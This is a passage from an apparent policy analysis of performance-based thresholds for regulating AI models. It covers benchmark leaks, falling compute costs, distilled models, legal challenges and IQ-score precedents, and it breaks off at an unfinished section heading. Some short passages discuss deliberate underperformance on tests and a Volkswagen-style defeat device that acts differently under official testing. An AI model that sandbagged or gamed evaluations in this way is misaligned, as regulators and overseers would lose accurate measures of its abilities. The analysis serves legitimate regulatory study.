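To test the method, the researchers changed between 0.5% and 5% of the results from wrong to right. When the method used estimates made before the changes, it ranked an altered answer as more suspicious than an untouched one more than 99.5% of the time. Average precision, roughly the share of flagged answers that had been altered, ranged from 0.80 to 0.99. The method did less well when the researchers had only the altered data, because the false answers affected the estimates.

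This was a fairly easy trial because Li and colleagues had altered weak models' answers to hard items, where a correct answer is most surprising. A leak that helped most models would instead make the item look easy. The researchers did not try the method on deliberate underperformance. Unexpected failures could prompt further testing, but they can also come from uneven abilities, so a regulator should not penalise a developer on this evidence alone.

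Volkswagen is the best-known case of a company tuning a product to a regulatory test. About 11 million of its diesel cars worldwide contained software that detected the official laboratory test and ran the emission controls fully only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable instruments, and the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company in September 2015.

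Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of the cost of buying back and repairing cars. That September, the European Union began to require road tests under ordinary driving conditions for new types of car, in addition to the laboratory test, a change it had been preparing before the scandal. A 2018 regulation also let the European Commission test cars itself and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

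An AI regulator could do much the same by testing models without warning after release and letting outside researchers report results that contradict the official score. Deceit would be harder to prove, though, because a model's performance depends on the user's skill, and users often find better techniques after release.

The incentive to evade the rule also depends on the size of the penalty. If avoiding the rule saves a company $20 million and the regulator catches one evader in four, a fine below $80 million leaves evasion profitable on average. A large laboratory also risks its reputation. A small firm may be unable to pay such a fine, so the regulator might need to suspend its sales instead.

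### The cost of secrecy

Keeping a test's questions secret also makes its flaws harder to find. When OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models had often failed, it found serious flaws in 59% of them. Some grading tests rejected correct solutions for not using a function name that the task never mentioned. At least six engineers reviewed each task, which was possible because the benchmark was public. A secret benchmark may have just as many flaws and far fewer people looking for them. A firm whose model scored one point above the rule's threshold would want to check the marking, but it could not do so without seeing the questions, even if it had a legal right to contest the result.

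Regulators can limit the problem by keeping the questions secret and publishing the procedure. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) classes Chatbot Arena as a private evaluator because it hides part of its evaluation process, even though the public writes the questions and votes. An unpublished policy on private versions of models gave some companies an advantage there.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard have an audit trail with audit results, any hidden requirements in the grading, checks for leaks, and a second score on a cleaner set of tasks. A regulator could publish most of this without revealing live questions. It could also release questions once it stopped using them, so that firms could check past marking. But released questions can no longer serve as secure anchors, so the regulator would have to hold some back for future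 links, and firms could not check those.

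## Which small, efficient models would the rule cover?

Even with secret tests and honest developers, a rule with a fixed reference would cover more models every year, because the compute needed to reach the legal level keeps falling.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

Ho and colleagues used their capability scale to estimate the speed of this change. They began with three generations of Meta's Llama models. Meta trained several sizes in each generation with the same methods and data, so comparing the sizes shows how much capability extra compute buys. They then measured how much more capability the leading models got from a fixed amount of compute each year. The two numbers together give the yearly saving:

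yearly fall in compute needed = exp(capability gained per year at fixed compute ÷ capability gained per unit of log compute) = exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The second number comes from only 12 models, so the result is rough. The Llama 2 models alone imply a fourfold fall each year, and the Llama 3.1 models imply a twentyfold fall. The full range runs from 1 (no fall) to 50.

Other estimates differ just as much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the fall at two- to sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. At the slow end, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate from 231 language models that the requirement halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, or fell about 2.7-fold a year. The fastest estimate is in Scher's 2025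 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Scher found falls of 16- to 60-fold a year in recent data and made an overall guess of twentyfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

The table applies four of these rates to a level of performance that first took 10^26 operations. The last column starts from Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of about $70 million for 10^26 operations.

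| Yearly fall | After one year | After two years | After three years | Cost after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold | 3.7 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 5.1 × 10^24 | $3.6 million |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $320,000 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^23 | $70,000 |
| 20-fold | 5.0 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^22 | $9,000 |

At the sixfold rate, a developer could match the original model using fewer operations than the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about 15 months. At the slowest rate in the table, that would take about 28 months. A university could probably afford the three-year cost at the sixfold rate, and a hobbyist could afford it at the twentyfold rate.

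Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models to isolate the effect of better training methods. Scher included them and asked only how soon somebody matched an older model with less compute. Scher's question is the relevant one for a rule with a fixed reference, because the rule would cover any model that reaches the legal level, including a distilled one. The sixfold figure may therefore be too low for this purpose, although Scher notes that Ho and colleagues got similar results when they included distilled models.

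Scher's figure is probably too high. Readers of the post objected that later models are more likely to have trained for popular benchmarks and that more test questions leak over time, and Scher accepted both points. The results also range from a twofold yearly fall at one score level to a 30,000-fold fall at another. One pair of models from the Chinese company Alibaba supports a fast rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, which works out to roughly 40-fold a year. But the newer model writes much more text before it answers and costs more to run, so some of the expense moved from training to use.

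The best evidence for slower progress comes from Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest scores that developers typically reach with a given amount of compute. On four of six benchmarks, these limits, when estimated from earlier models, still held for later ones, but in mathematics the limit kept rising. A fixed reference based on mathematics would therefore cover small models sooner than one based on the four stable benchmarks.

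### Where efficiency matters most

The compute needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen most at modest levels. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among major developers, the least compute that achieved 15% on MMLU-Pro, after a correction for guessing, fell 50-fold over the period. With small developers included, it fell about 8,000-fold. At the frontier, however, they attribute 80–90% of performance to training compute.

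This difference affects how much a performance test adds to a compute threshold. Near the frontier, the two would cover mostly the same models, because few developers can reach it without enormous amounts of compute. But a fixed reference soon falls below the frontier, where compute is a much poorer guide to capability. However, the study excluded reasoning models and relied on outside estimates of compute for some large commercial models.

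Mertens and colleagues also found large differences within companies. After allowing for release date and compute, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th percentile from the same developer. Even within one company in one year, then, no single amount of compute corresponds to the level of performance set by the rule.

### Models that run on one graphics card

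A model can be small because it has few parameters, and so takes little compute to run, or because its developer used little compute to train it. The two are related. Mertens and colleagues calculate training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training data. By that formula, a model with 33 billion parameters would need about 500 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, which is implausible. The three American state laws therefore exclude models of this size almost automatically.

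Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that a top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run small open models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the lag in real use may be longer, because developers are more likely to optimise small open models for specific benchmarks.

Suppose a law had used GPT-4o as a fixed reference, as in Hobbhahn and colleagues' example for the EU. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4o scored 49% on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond in May 2024, slightly higher than in Hobbhahn and colleagues' data. Fifteen months later, at least 21 models that fit on one gaming graphics card had matched that score. Of these, 11 also matched GPT-4o's 74% on MMLU-Pro, which tests a wider range of subjects, six fell short, and four had no MMLU-Pro score in the data. Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, with about 4 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o by 12 points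 on GPQA-Diamond but trailed it by 22 on MMLU-Pro. The law would have covered Hunyuan-4B if it used GPQA-Diamond alone, but not if it required a match on both benchmarks.

Commercial budget models raise the same issue. CAISI could not clearly distinguish GPT-5.4 mini's performance from that of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which performed about as well as GPT-5. A rule with GPT-5 as its fixed reference would therefore have come close to covering a budget model within nine months. But GPT-5.4 mini's abilities are uneven. It came close to GPT-5.5 in mathematics but got less than half of GPT-5.5's score on the cybersecurity test.

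### Who would have to comply?

Large companies, including Microsoft, Alibaba and OpenAI, built most of the 21 models and could probably afford to meet the duties. But researchers at Stanford University, the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and the start-up Contextual AI built one of them, s1-32B. It scored 60% on GPQA-Diamond, so a rule based on that benchmark would have covered it. Others came from Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models.

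The rule may burden people who fine-tune other people's models the most. Mertens and colleagues traced 770 models on a public leaderboard to 211 base models. If a law treated every modified version as a separate model, the number of covered models could grow several times faster than the number of original ones. The duties could also fall on the wrong person. Suppose the reference model, Alder, scores 62, and a company releases a model that scores 60. If a student fine-tunes that model until it scores 63, the student would have to write a safety plan, and the company would have no duties even though it did nearly all the work.

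California's legislature removed the "similar performance" clause from SB 1047 partly because of these worries. When Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, he made the opposite complaint, that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill still covered.

### New York's clause on distilled models

New York's legislators tried to cover some efficient models without testing their performance. The RAISE Act originally covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It also covered models distilled from those, which legislators later limited to distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing. According to the Center for Data Innovation, amendments in March 2026 replaced both the distillation clause and the $100 million floor with California's wording.

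Distillation was a sensible target. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. But the $5 million floor might have excluded similar models. If the teacher took 10^26 operations to train, a student using 3% of that compute would take 3 × 10^24 operations, which would cost about $2.1 million at Heim and Koessler's price.

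The clause also depended on a model's origins. It would have covered a costly distilled model that performed poorly, but not an equally costly and much better model trained from scratch. It would also have left out a model distilled from another distilled model, because it applied only when the teacher met the main definition. And officials would have needed to know which teacher a developer used, which a foreign company or an anonymous open-weight developer might not disclose. A performance trigger avoids these problems because it does not depend on how the developer made the model.

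### Should equal scores bring equal duties?

If a model is dangerous because of what it can do, its development cost is irrelevant. An attack on a hospital's computers does the same damage whether the model used cost $100 million or $300,000 to develop. Small open-weight models may be harder to control, because people can run them at home, where no company can detect or block misuse. Mertens and colleagues warn that cheaper models lower costs for malicious users too. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments will have to lower their compute thresholds as dangerous models become easier to train, and that compute-based rules would probably stop working if one consumer graphics card were enough to train such a model.

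A model can be useful to attackers even if it is not among the most capable. Epoch AI's research list, *Open-weight models*, includes an October 2026 study of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that trails the best closed models in cybersecurity. Firefox's developers publish the code for security fixes before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned those fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

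One argument against equal duties is that general scores predict particular dangers poorly. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind the frontier in overall capability. It later found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. These measurements cover different models and dates, but they suggest that a model can match an old frontier model overall before it does so at hacking. GPT-5.4 mini, which is strong at mathematics and weak at cybersecurity, fits the same pattern. A rule based on general scores could impose duties meant for dangerous models on a model that is good at mathematics but poor at hacking.

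Small models may also match older ones on tests without matching them in ordinary use. *How far behind are open models?* compared open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks. The open-weight models trailed by 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 months on public ones. A model that equals Alder on public tests could therefore be several months of progress behind it elsewhere. This is mainly a reason for regulators to use private tests, which would remove much of the distortion.

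The third argument is that old capabilities are already common and better understood. If thirty free models can do what Alder did, putting duties on the thirty-first achieves little, because anyone who wants to misuse that ability can use one of the others. This is a strong argument against covering every later model that reaches Alder's level, but it is weaker for the first open-weight one, which may give people access to an ability that only a few companies controlled before. Experience with Alder is also of little use in judging a new model's safeguards, since its developer may not have added any.

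These arguments count more against a general score than against using a fixed reference at all. A fixed reference for one dangerous ability, measured with private tests, would answer the first two. The third depends on what the law requires. Requiring a model's weights to be kept secret does little good if anyone can download an equivalent model, but requiring accidents to be reported is useful however many similar models exist.

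### What a moving reference changes

A moving reference releases old models from a rule sooner when progress is faster. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that pace, a rule that covered every model within 14 points of the leader would release each leading model after about a year. Progress may have sped up since. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models in 2026 trailed the leaders by eight points, or four months, which implies about 24 points a year. At that pace, the same rule would release a leading model after about seven months.

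The drawback is that a developer's duties depend on what its rivals release. Suppose a start-up begins training a model in January and expects it to score 140 in July. The leading model scores 150, so the rule covers any model that scores 136 or more. If a rival releases a model that scores 157 before July, the threshold rises to 143 and the start-up has no duties. If the rival delays its launch, the rule covers the start-up's model and the start-up has to comply. The start-up must therefore prepare for duties that may never apply or risk being unready if they do.

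With a moving reference, the rule can also stop covering a model too early. It would stop covering GLM-5.3 once the leading models were far enough ahead, even if defenders had not learned to install security fixes faster.

### How many models would each approach cover?

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed fixed compute thresholds and how many will be close to the largest model of the day. It assumes that total AI compute will grow about fourfold a year and that developers will divide the part used for training among large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023.

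The median forecast is that 165 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. For a threshold of 10^26, the median is 81 models, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148. If the threshold instead moves to cover models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest model, the median stays between 14 and 16 new models a year.

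Comparing 165 with 15 would be misleading because 165 is a running total and 15 counts only one year's releases. The differences between successive yearly totals give a fairer comparison.

| Year | New models above 10^25 | New models above 10^26 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 22 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 32 | 17 | 15 |
| 2027 | 40 | 23 | 16 |
| 2028 | 48 | 34 | 15 |

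On this basis, the fixed thresholds cover about two to three times as many new models in 2028 as the moving one does. The running totals still matter if developers have continuing duties, such as reporting accidents, for every old model.

Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within its 90% interval. They had used data from those years to build the method, so this is weaker support than a test on new data would be. The steady count under the moving threshold follows partly from their assumption that developers will keep dividing compute between large and small models as before. Their data include only notable models and so miss many small ones.

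A fixed performance reference would probably cover more models than fixed compute thresholds would. Suppose lawmakers set the reference at the performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations at the end of 2025. If the compute every developer needed to reach that performance fell sixfold each year, a model would need less than 3 × 10^24 operations to reach it in 2028. The rule would cover all 48 new models above 10^25 operations, compared with 34 under a compute threshold of 10^26. It would also cover smaller models that the forecast mostly leaves out.

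A moving performance reference might not keep the number low either. A rule with the 12-month tolerance that Brundage and colleagues use could cover a model that runs on a home computer, since models that run on a single gaming card were 6 to 12 months behind in 2025. To exclude such models, lawmakers would need a tolerance of less than 6 months, which would also exclude DeepSeek V4 Pro by CAISI's measure.

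## Could courts and regulators apply a line drawn by test score?

Whichever reference lawmakers choose, some developers will be close to the line, and a few will go to court. A judge will have to decide what the developer should have known, whether the agency had the power to set the line there, and how far to trust a score.

### What a developer can know in advance

A score can trigger duties, such as an independent audit, that apply after training and before release. But the score comes too late to be much use in regulating development itself, as the Institute for Law and AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out.

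SB 1047's performance clause was meant to get around this by relying on the performance that "could reasonably be expected". Suppose a law uses those words and sets its line at 62, the score of the reference model Alder. A developer planning a model called Maple trains several small versions, sees how their scores rise with compute, and extends the trend. The developer forecasts a score of 60 for Maple, and its forecasts are typically off by about 4 points.

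If the errors follow a bell curve, Maple has about a 31% chance of scoring 62 or more. The word "could" suggests a one-in-three chance is enough. A judge who reads the clause as "will probably" would leave Maple out. If even a one-in-six chance counts, the law covers every model with a forecast of 58 or more. The choice of reading can therefore move the line by four points, even without a linking error.

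The Senate's version of the clause also tied the expectation to the amount of compute. A developer would have had to work out how much compute is now needed to match the performance that took 10^26 operations in 2024. Researchers' estimates of the rate of progress range from 2.7-fold to 20-fold a year, which puts the 2026 figure between 2.5 × 10^23 and 1.4 × 10^25 operations. A planned run of 10^24 operations would be above the line by some credible estimates and below it by others.

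A court could check the developer's claim about what score it expected against other evidence, the best of which would be documents from before the training run, such as forecasts, results of small trial runs and presentations to investors. A company that promised investors a rival to Alder would struggle to persuade a judge that it expected a score of 55. If the developer made no forecast, experts could testify about what similar companies achieved with the same compute, since "reasonably" normally refers to what a sensible developer would have expected.

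The final score can be misleading evidence of what a developer expected. A model with an honest forecast of 58 and the same typical error will score 66 or higher about once in 44 attempts. Developers also have a reason not to forecast carefully, because a forecast can be used as evidence against them. A law that relies on expectations should probably require developers to record them.

American courts can strike down a penal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. A clause that names neither the benchmarks nor the margin would be open to challenge on that ground, especially if it carried criminal penalties.

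### Who may move the line?

Legislatures are slow, so a statute often states a general definition and an agency fills in the detail. This became riskier for federal agencies in 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Courts now follow the agency only as far as its reasoning persuades them, unless Congress has expressly told it to define the term.

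*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with electric motors. A federal energy law covers "small electric motors", and in 2010 the Department of Energy decided that this included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. The court upheld the department's reading because the statute was ambiguous and the reading was reasonable. Today a judge would choose the better of the two readings.

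"Similar performance" is at least as open to argument as "small". Suppose a federal statute covers models with performance similar to Alder's but doesn't say who decides what counts as similar. The agency announces that Alder's old score of 62 equals 51 on a new benchmark, and that any score within five points of that is similar. A developer whose model scores 47 sues. The five-point margin is an interpretation of the statute, so the judge would decide it afresh. The conversion from 62 to 51 is closer to a finding of fact, and courts still defer to agencies on facts after *Loper Bright*, so the conversion might be safer in court than the margin.

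Congress can avoid most of this by expressly telling an agency to set and update the equivalent score. But if the statute only lets the agency update a compute figure, the agency might not be able to switch to another measure after a technical breakthrough. Very broad permission could run into constitutional limits on delegating legislative power. Those limits are weak at present. A statute needs only to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes under this doctrine only twice, both times in 1935.

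Justice Neil Gorsuch has proposed a stricter test, under which Congress would make "all the relevant policy decisions" and leave agencies the details. Converting a score from one benchmark to another looks like a detail, but choosing how much weight to give mathematics relative to agent tasks looks like a policy decision, because that choice alone can determine which of two models the law covers.

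Even an agency with clear authority may be too slow. It normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments, respond to them, publish the final rule and then wait another 30 to 60 days for it to take effect. This takes several months to several years, and White House review of economically important rules typically adds several months. The best scores on ARC-AGI-3 went from almost zero to almost perfect within six months of its launch, so an agency that proposed using the test at launch could easily have finished the rule after the test had saturated.

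Congress can set deadlines or shorten the procedure, and agencies can skip steps for "good cause". The Commerce Department did so in October 2023, when it waived the usual 30-day wait for controls on selling advanced chips to China. But developers can check a proposed conversion during the comment period, when a mistake is easier to correct than after a lawsuit.

### Relying on a private index

A statute could avoid some of this work by naming an existing scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. But Epoch AI, a private organisation, could then change who had legal duties each time it improved its methods, with no public comment and perhaps without intending to.

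Federal regulations that adopt a private technical standard usually name a particular edition, and later editions have no legal force until the agency adopts them. Fixing the edition would stop Epoch AI from moving the line by accident, but the legal edition would soon lack the newest benchmarks and models. Adopting each new edition would bring back the delays of rulemaking. A government scale would have the same problem. CAISI changed its set of benchmarks between May and July 2026, which was easy because no law depended on them.

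Revising the scale can also bring models that are already released under the rule. Suppose a company releases a model in 2027 with a score just below the line. In 2028 the agency refits its scale with new results, which puts the model just above the line. The company can no longer comply with any requirement to audit the model before release, and it can't withdraw the weights if it has published them.

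American courts generally presume that laws and regulations apply only to the future unless the legislature clearly says otherwise. An agency would therefore struggle to fine the company for skipping an audit that nobody required in 2027. The agency could more easily impose a continuing duty, such as reporting future accidents. The company could fairly complain about that too, since neither its model nor its conduct has changed.

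### IQ scores and the death penalty

The closest American precedent for letting a test score decide a legal question comes from death penalty cases. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disability and left the states to decide who qualifies. Several states require an IQ of 70 or below, about two standard deviations under the average of 100. They also require serious difficulties in everyday life and signs of the disability before adulthood.

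Freddie Lee Hall, a Florida prisoner, had scored 71 on an IQ test. Florida's courts treated any score above 70 as final and refused to hear other evidence of intellectual disability. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that this was unconstitutional. The majority explained that a score of 71 represents a range of about 66 to 76 with 95% confidence. When a score falls within the test's margin of error around the cutoff, the prisoner must be able to present other evidence.

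In Hall, the Court rejected a rule because it treated an estimated score as exact. The Court did not forbid a line at 70, and it did not object to states that refuse further evidence only when a score is above 75, which is 70 plus a five-point allowance for error.

In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito objected that a single five-point allowance ignores differences between tests. The standard error of Hall's latest test was 2.16 points, less than half that allowance. Margins for AI scores also vary. CAISI's margin was 28 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 46 for GPT-5.4 mini, so a uniform allowance of 28 would have been too small for GPT-5.4 mini.

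Alito also warned against tying the law to the views of private professional associations. In 1992, one association raised its suggested IQ limit from 70 to a range of 70 to 75, then in 2002 it returned to about 70. Associations can also disagree with one another, and they write definitions for purposes such as deciding who should receive social services. A similar objection applies to Epoch AI's index, which exists to track AI progress, not to assign legal duties.

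### When the norms get old

An IQ score compares a person with a sample of people whose average the publisher sets at 100. People tend to score about 0.3 points higher for each year since that sample was tested, which psychologists call the Flynn effect. A person will therefore score about three points higher on a ten-year-old test than on a new one.

Defence lawyers have asked courts to subtract these points, and prosecutors have replied that nobody knows the exact rate. Flynn (2009) answered in *The WAIS-III and WAIS-IV* that leaving inflated scores alone is the worst option, because everyone agrees that the gains are substantial. *Standard of practice and Flynn Effect testimony in death penalty cases* goes further and argues that unadjusted scores are invalid.

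The Sixth Circuit's *Black v. Carpenter* (2017) shows how difficult this can be for judges. Byron Black, a Tennessee prisoner, had scored 73 in 1993, and his experts wanted to lower that score to 69. The state's experts said that psychologists did not routinely make such corrections. Black lost mainly because his childhood scores, between 83 and 97, would have stayed above 70 even after adjustment. Chief Judge Guy Cole therefore thought the court did not need to discuss the Flynn effect in general, and he declined to join that part of the opinion.

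The other two judges discussed it anyway. They reasoned that people with average scores in 1917 would average 70 on a test with 2017 norms, while average people in 2017 would score 130 on 1917 norms. They concluded that if *Atkins* had been decided in 1917, adjusted scores would now exempt most of the population from execution.

That conclusion seems backwards. A court could reach it only by subtracting 30 points from scores on a current test, which are not inflated in that way. Against a fixed 1917 standard, people today would score higher, and hardly anyone would qualify for the exemption. The adjustment Black wanted works like a moving reference, comparing people with others of their own time and exempting roughly the same small share of each generation. If appeal judges can confuse fixed and moving references for IQ, a statute on AI should state which one it uses.

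### Five scores and no rule

Courts also have to decide what to do when several scores disagree. Joseph Smith, a prisoner in Alabama, had scores of 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. The margin of error on the lowest score extended down to 69. A federal district court called it a close case, considered evidence about his everyday functioning and found him intellectually disabled.

The Supreme Court agreed in 2025 to decide how courts may consider the combined effect of multiple IQ scores. It dismissed the case, *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), without answering. The dismissal effectively spares Smith from execution, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court decision on death row IQ case will spare prisoner's life* (2026), but other courts still have no rule to follow.

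The justices' separate opinions discuss several ways to treat the scores. Applied to Smith's five, they give quite different numbers:

| Method | Result for Smith |
|---|---|
| Highest score | 78 |
| Average | 74.6 |
| Median | 74 |
| Composite, if the tests correlate at 0.8 | about 72 |
| Lower end of the range around the lowest score | 69 |

The composite is lower than the average because scoring far below 100 on five tests is rarer than doing so on one. The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption, and a lower one would reduce the composite further.

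Justice Alito would have let courts use a composite, a median or an expert's judgement of where the scores cluster. He warned that without clear criteria these cases would become "battles of experts". Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that both sides agreed the Constitution required no single formula, and that no expert who testified about Smith had combined his scores by any of the proposed methods.

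They also disagreed about whether errors tend to make scores too low or too high. Alito argued that higher scores are usually more accurate, because anxiety, tiredness or lack of effort can only lower a result. Sotomayor cited specialists who think a person with several scores near the boundary may have a true score below all of them. An AI model's score can be too low because of a poor prompt or deliberate underperformance, or too high because the questions leaked. An agency that runs five benchmarks therefore can't safely rely on either the highest or the lowest score, and should decide how to use the scores before it sees them.

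### Where the comparison fails

The biggest difference is the harm a mistake can do. In *Hall*, the Court was protecting people from an unconstitutional execution. A developer whose model is wrongly covered usually faces audits and paperwork, so a court could accept a much higher rate of error.

Besides test scores, judges in IQ cases can consider whether a person managed money, held a job or lived independently. An AI model has no equally well-established record of everyday functioning, although a judge could consider how customers use it and what outside testers have found.

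The publisher of one adult IQ test set its norms with 2,450 people, while CAISI fitted its May scale to 35 models. But a laboratory can test a model thousands of times, whereas Smith's five scores took about 35 years to accumulate. Repeated testing does not reduce linking error, though.

The length of litigation may be the most serious obstacle. Smith took his last IQ test in 2017, the district court ruled in 2021, and the case ended in 2026. Few AI models stay on sale for nine years. After such a delay, an agency might win authority over a model that is no longer used, while a developer that won would already have paid for years of compliance.

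### School standards on a national scale

American education officials already translate cut scores from many tests onto one scale. Each state decides what its pupils must score to count as proficient. *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (Yee and Cramer, 2026) converts those standards into scores on NAEP, the national survey of pupils. If 70% of a school's pupils meet the state standard and 70% score at least 241 on NAEP, the school's results suggest the standard is equivalent to 241. The report then combines the results from all the participating schools in the state.

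For fourth-grade reading in 2022, the equivalents ranged from 193 in Virginia to 242 in Massachusetts and Rhode Island. Officials could not have seen this range from the states' own pass rates.

The same data show that a converted line can depend on who takes the tests. Ten states used a shared test with the same standard, but in eighth-grade mathematics that standard was equivalent to 289 in California and 299 in Montana, each with a standard error of 1.4 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain that gap. Yee and Cramer note that differences in teaching and test content can affect the estimates, and that a state's equivalent can change between years even if the state changes nothing. A line for AI might likewise depend on which company's models it is based on.

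According to its technical notes (2026), the National Center for Education Statistics publishes a standard error for each equivalent and warns readers when differences between the two tests account for more than half of the total variation. It left 11 jurisdictions out of eighth-grade mathematics because their data mixed different tests and too few pupils had taken the main one.

It also has a rule for standards close to a boundary. It adds two standard errors to the estimate and assigns the highest level that the result reaches. NAEP's "Proficient" level for fourth-grade reading starts at 238. A state standard at 236 counts as Proficient if its standard error is 1.5 points, but not if it is 0.5. If two AI models had the same score just below the line, a law that used this rule could cover only the one measured less precisely. That would at least give developers a reason to cooperate with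 further testing.

The federal government has published such comparisons since 2003, which shows that an agency can maintain a link between test scores and disclose its weaknesses for many years. But these classifications carry no penalty, so nobody goes to court over them, and they don't show whether a judge would enforce such a link against a company.

### A precise measure that failed

The export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s used theoretical operations per second, which a manufacturer could calculate from a computer's design before selling any machines. Unlike equated benchmark scores, this measure needed no test takers, anchors or links.

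The controls still stopped working as ordinary computers improved. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the Clinton administration kept revising the threshold to avoid harming the American computer industry. Officials would face similar pressure to revise a fixed performance line once cheap models reached it. Even with perfect measurement, they would have to judge whether covering those models still served a purpose.

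### How much error can the law accept?

Courts have not required test scores to be free of error, even where a life is at stake, and no test could meet that requirement. Under *Hall*, states could keep a line at an IQ of 70 as long as they took the margin of error into account and heard other evidence when a score was close to the line. By analogy, an AI agency would need to publish its margin of error, have good grounds for thinking the true error is no larger, and give developers a real chance to dispute a result.

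Current AI scales only partly meet those conditions. CAISI published its May margins without explaining which errors they include, and Costa had too few common models to put a tight limit on linking error. Developers also can't check how secret questions are marked. Until the scales improve, a score near the line could justify a request for more information, but it would be weak grounds for a fine or a ban on release.

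## How could a rule be designed to tolerate the errors?

A score near the legal threshold can justify examining whether the rule covers a model, but it is too uncertain to decide the matter. Lawmakers can allow for this uncertainty when they choose what legal consequences a score has and who has to prove what. They can also avoid linked scores by covering companies instead of models, or by testing for particular dangers.

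### Four uses for one score

In the simplest design, the rule's duties apply to a model if, and only if, it scores at or above the cut score. A regulator that sues a developer would normally have to prove that the model reached that score, although a statute can put the burden of proof on the developer instead. If the law treats the measured score as final, a model whose true ability is exactly at the cut has an even chance of being covered. Near the cut, the rule is then as likely to cover a model wrongly as to exempt one wrongly, unless an error in linking the benchmarks' scores has shifted the cut.

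A second design presumes, as the EU does, that the rule covers any model trained with more than a threshold amount of compute. A developer can exempt its model by proving with benchmark scores that it performs worse than the reference model. Needless coverage is still the more common error, because a model stays covered unless its developer has a convincing score, but it happens less often than under a compute threshold alone. The companies that have to run the tests can afford them, because they could afford a very large training run. This design does not cover efficient models below the compute threshold.

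A rule can also use the score to bring in low-compute models. The regulator has to show that such a model matches the reference and then decide whether the duties make sense for it. Missed models become the more common error, because someone has to notice each model, test it and make the case for covering it. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of frontier AI rules by CSIS, a Washington research institute, describes two versions of the power to add smaller models. The European AI Office can designate one directly. An abandoned draft of California's SB 53 would only have had the Attorney General report the danger to the Legislature, which would then have needed to pass another law.

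Finally, a regulator can use the score as a screen, with a high score leading only to further tests. The regulator can then set the threshold low, accepting many false alarms in order to miss few models. After a false alarm, the developer has to spend some staff time and provide access to the model, which is far less of a burden than a year of audits. Bommasani and colleagues recommend using compute in much the same way. The further tests need to provide a different kind of evidence, because more benchmarks linked in the same way would probably repeat the screen's mistakes.

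| Use of the score | Who has to prove what | More common error |
|---|---|---|
| Sole trigger | Normally the regulator, that the model is above the line | Either, depending on the burden and the link |
| Way out of a compute presumption | Developer, that the model is below the line | Needless coverage |
| Way in for low-compute models | Regulator, that the model is above the line and needs the duties | Missed models |
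| Screen for further testing | Nobody at first; the regulator before it imposes duties | False alarms, at low cost |

The last three uses work well together. Cedar, the hypothetical 2029 model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, would start as a covered model, but a low score could remove it from the rule. Birch, which matched the 2024 reference with only 3 × 10^25 operations, would start outside the rule. A high score would lead to further tests, and the regulator could then designate it as covered.

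### A guard band around the cut

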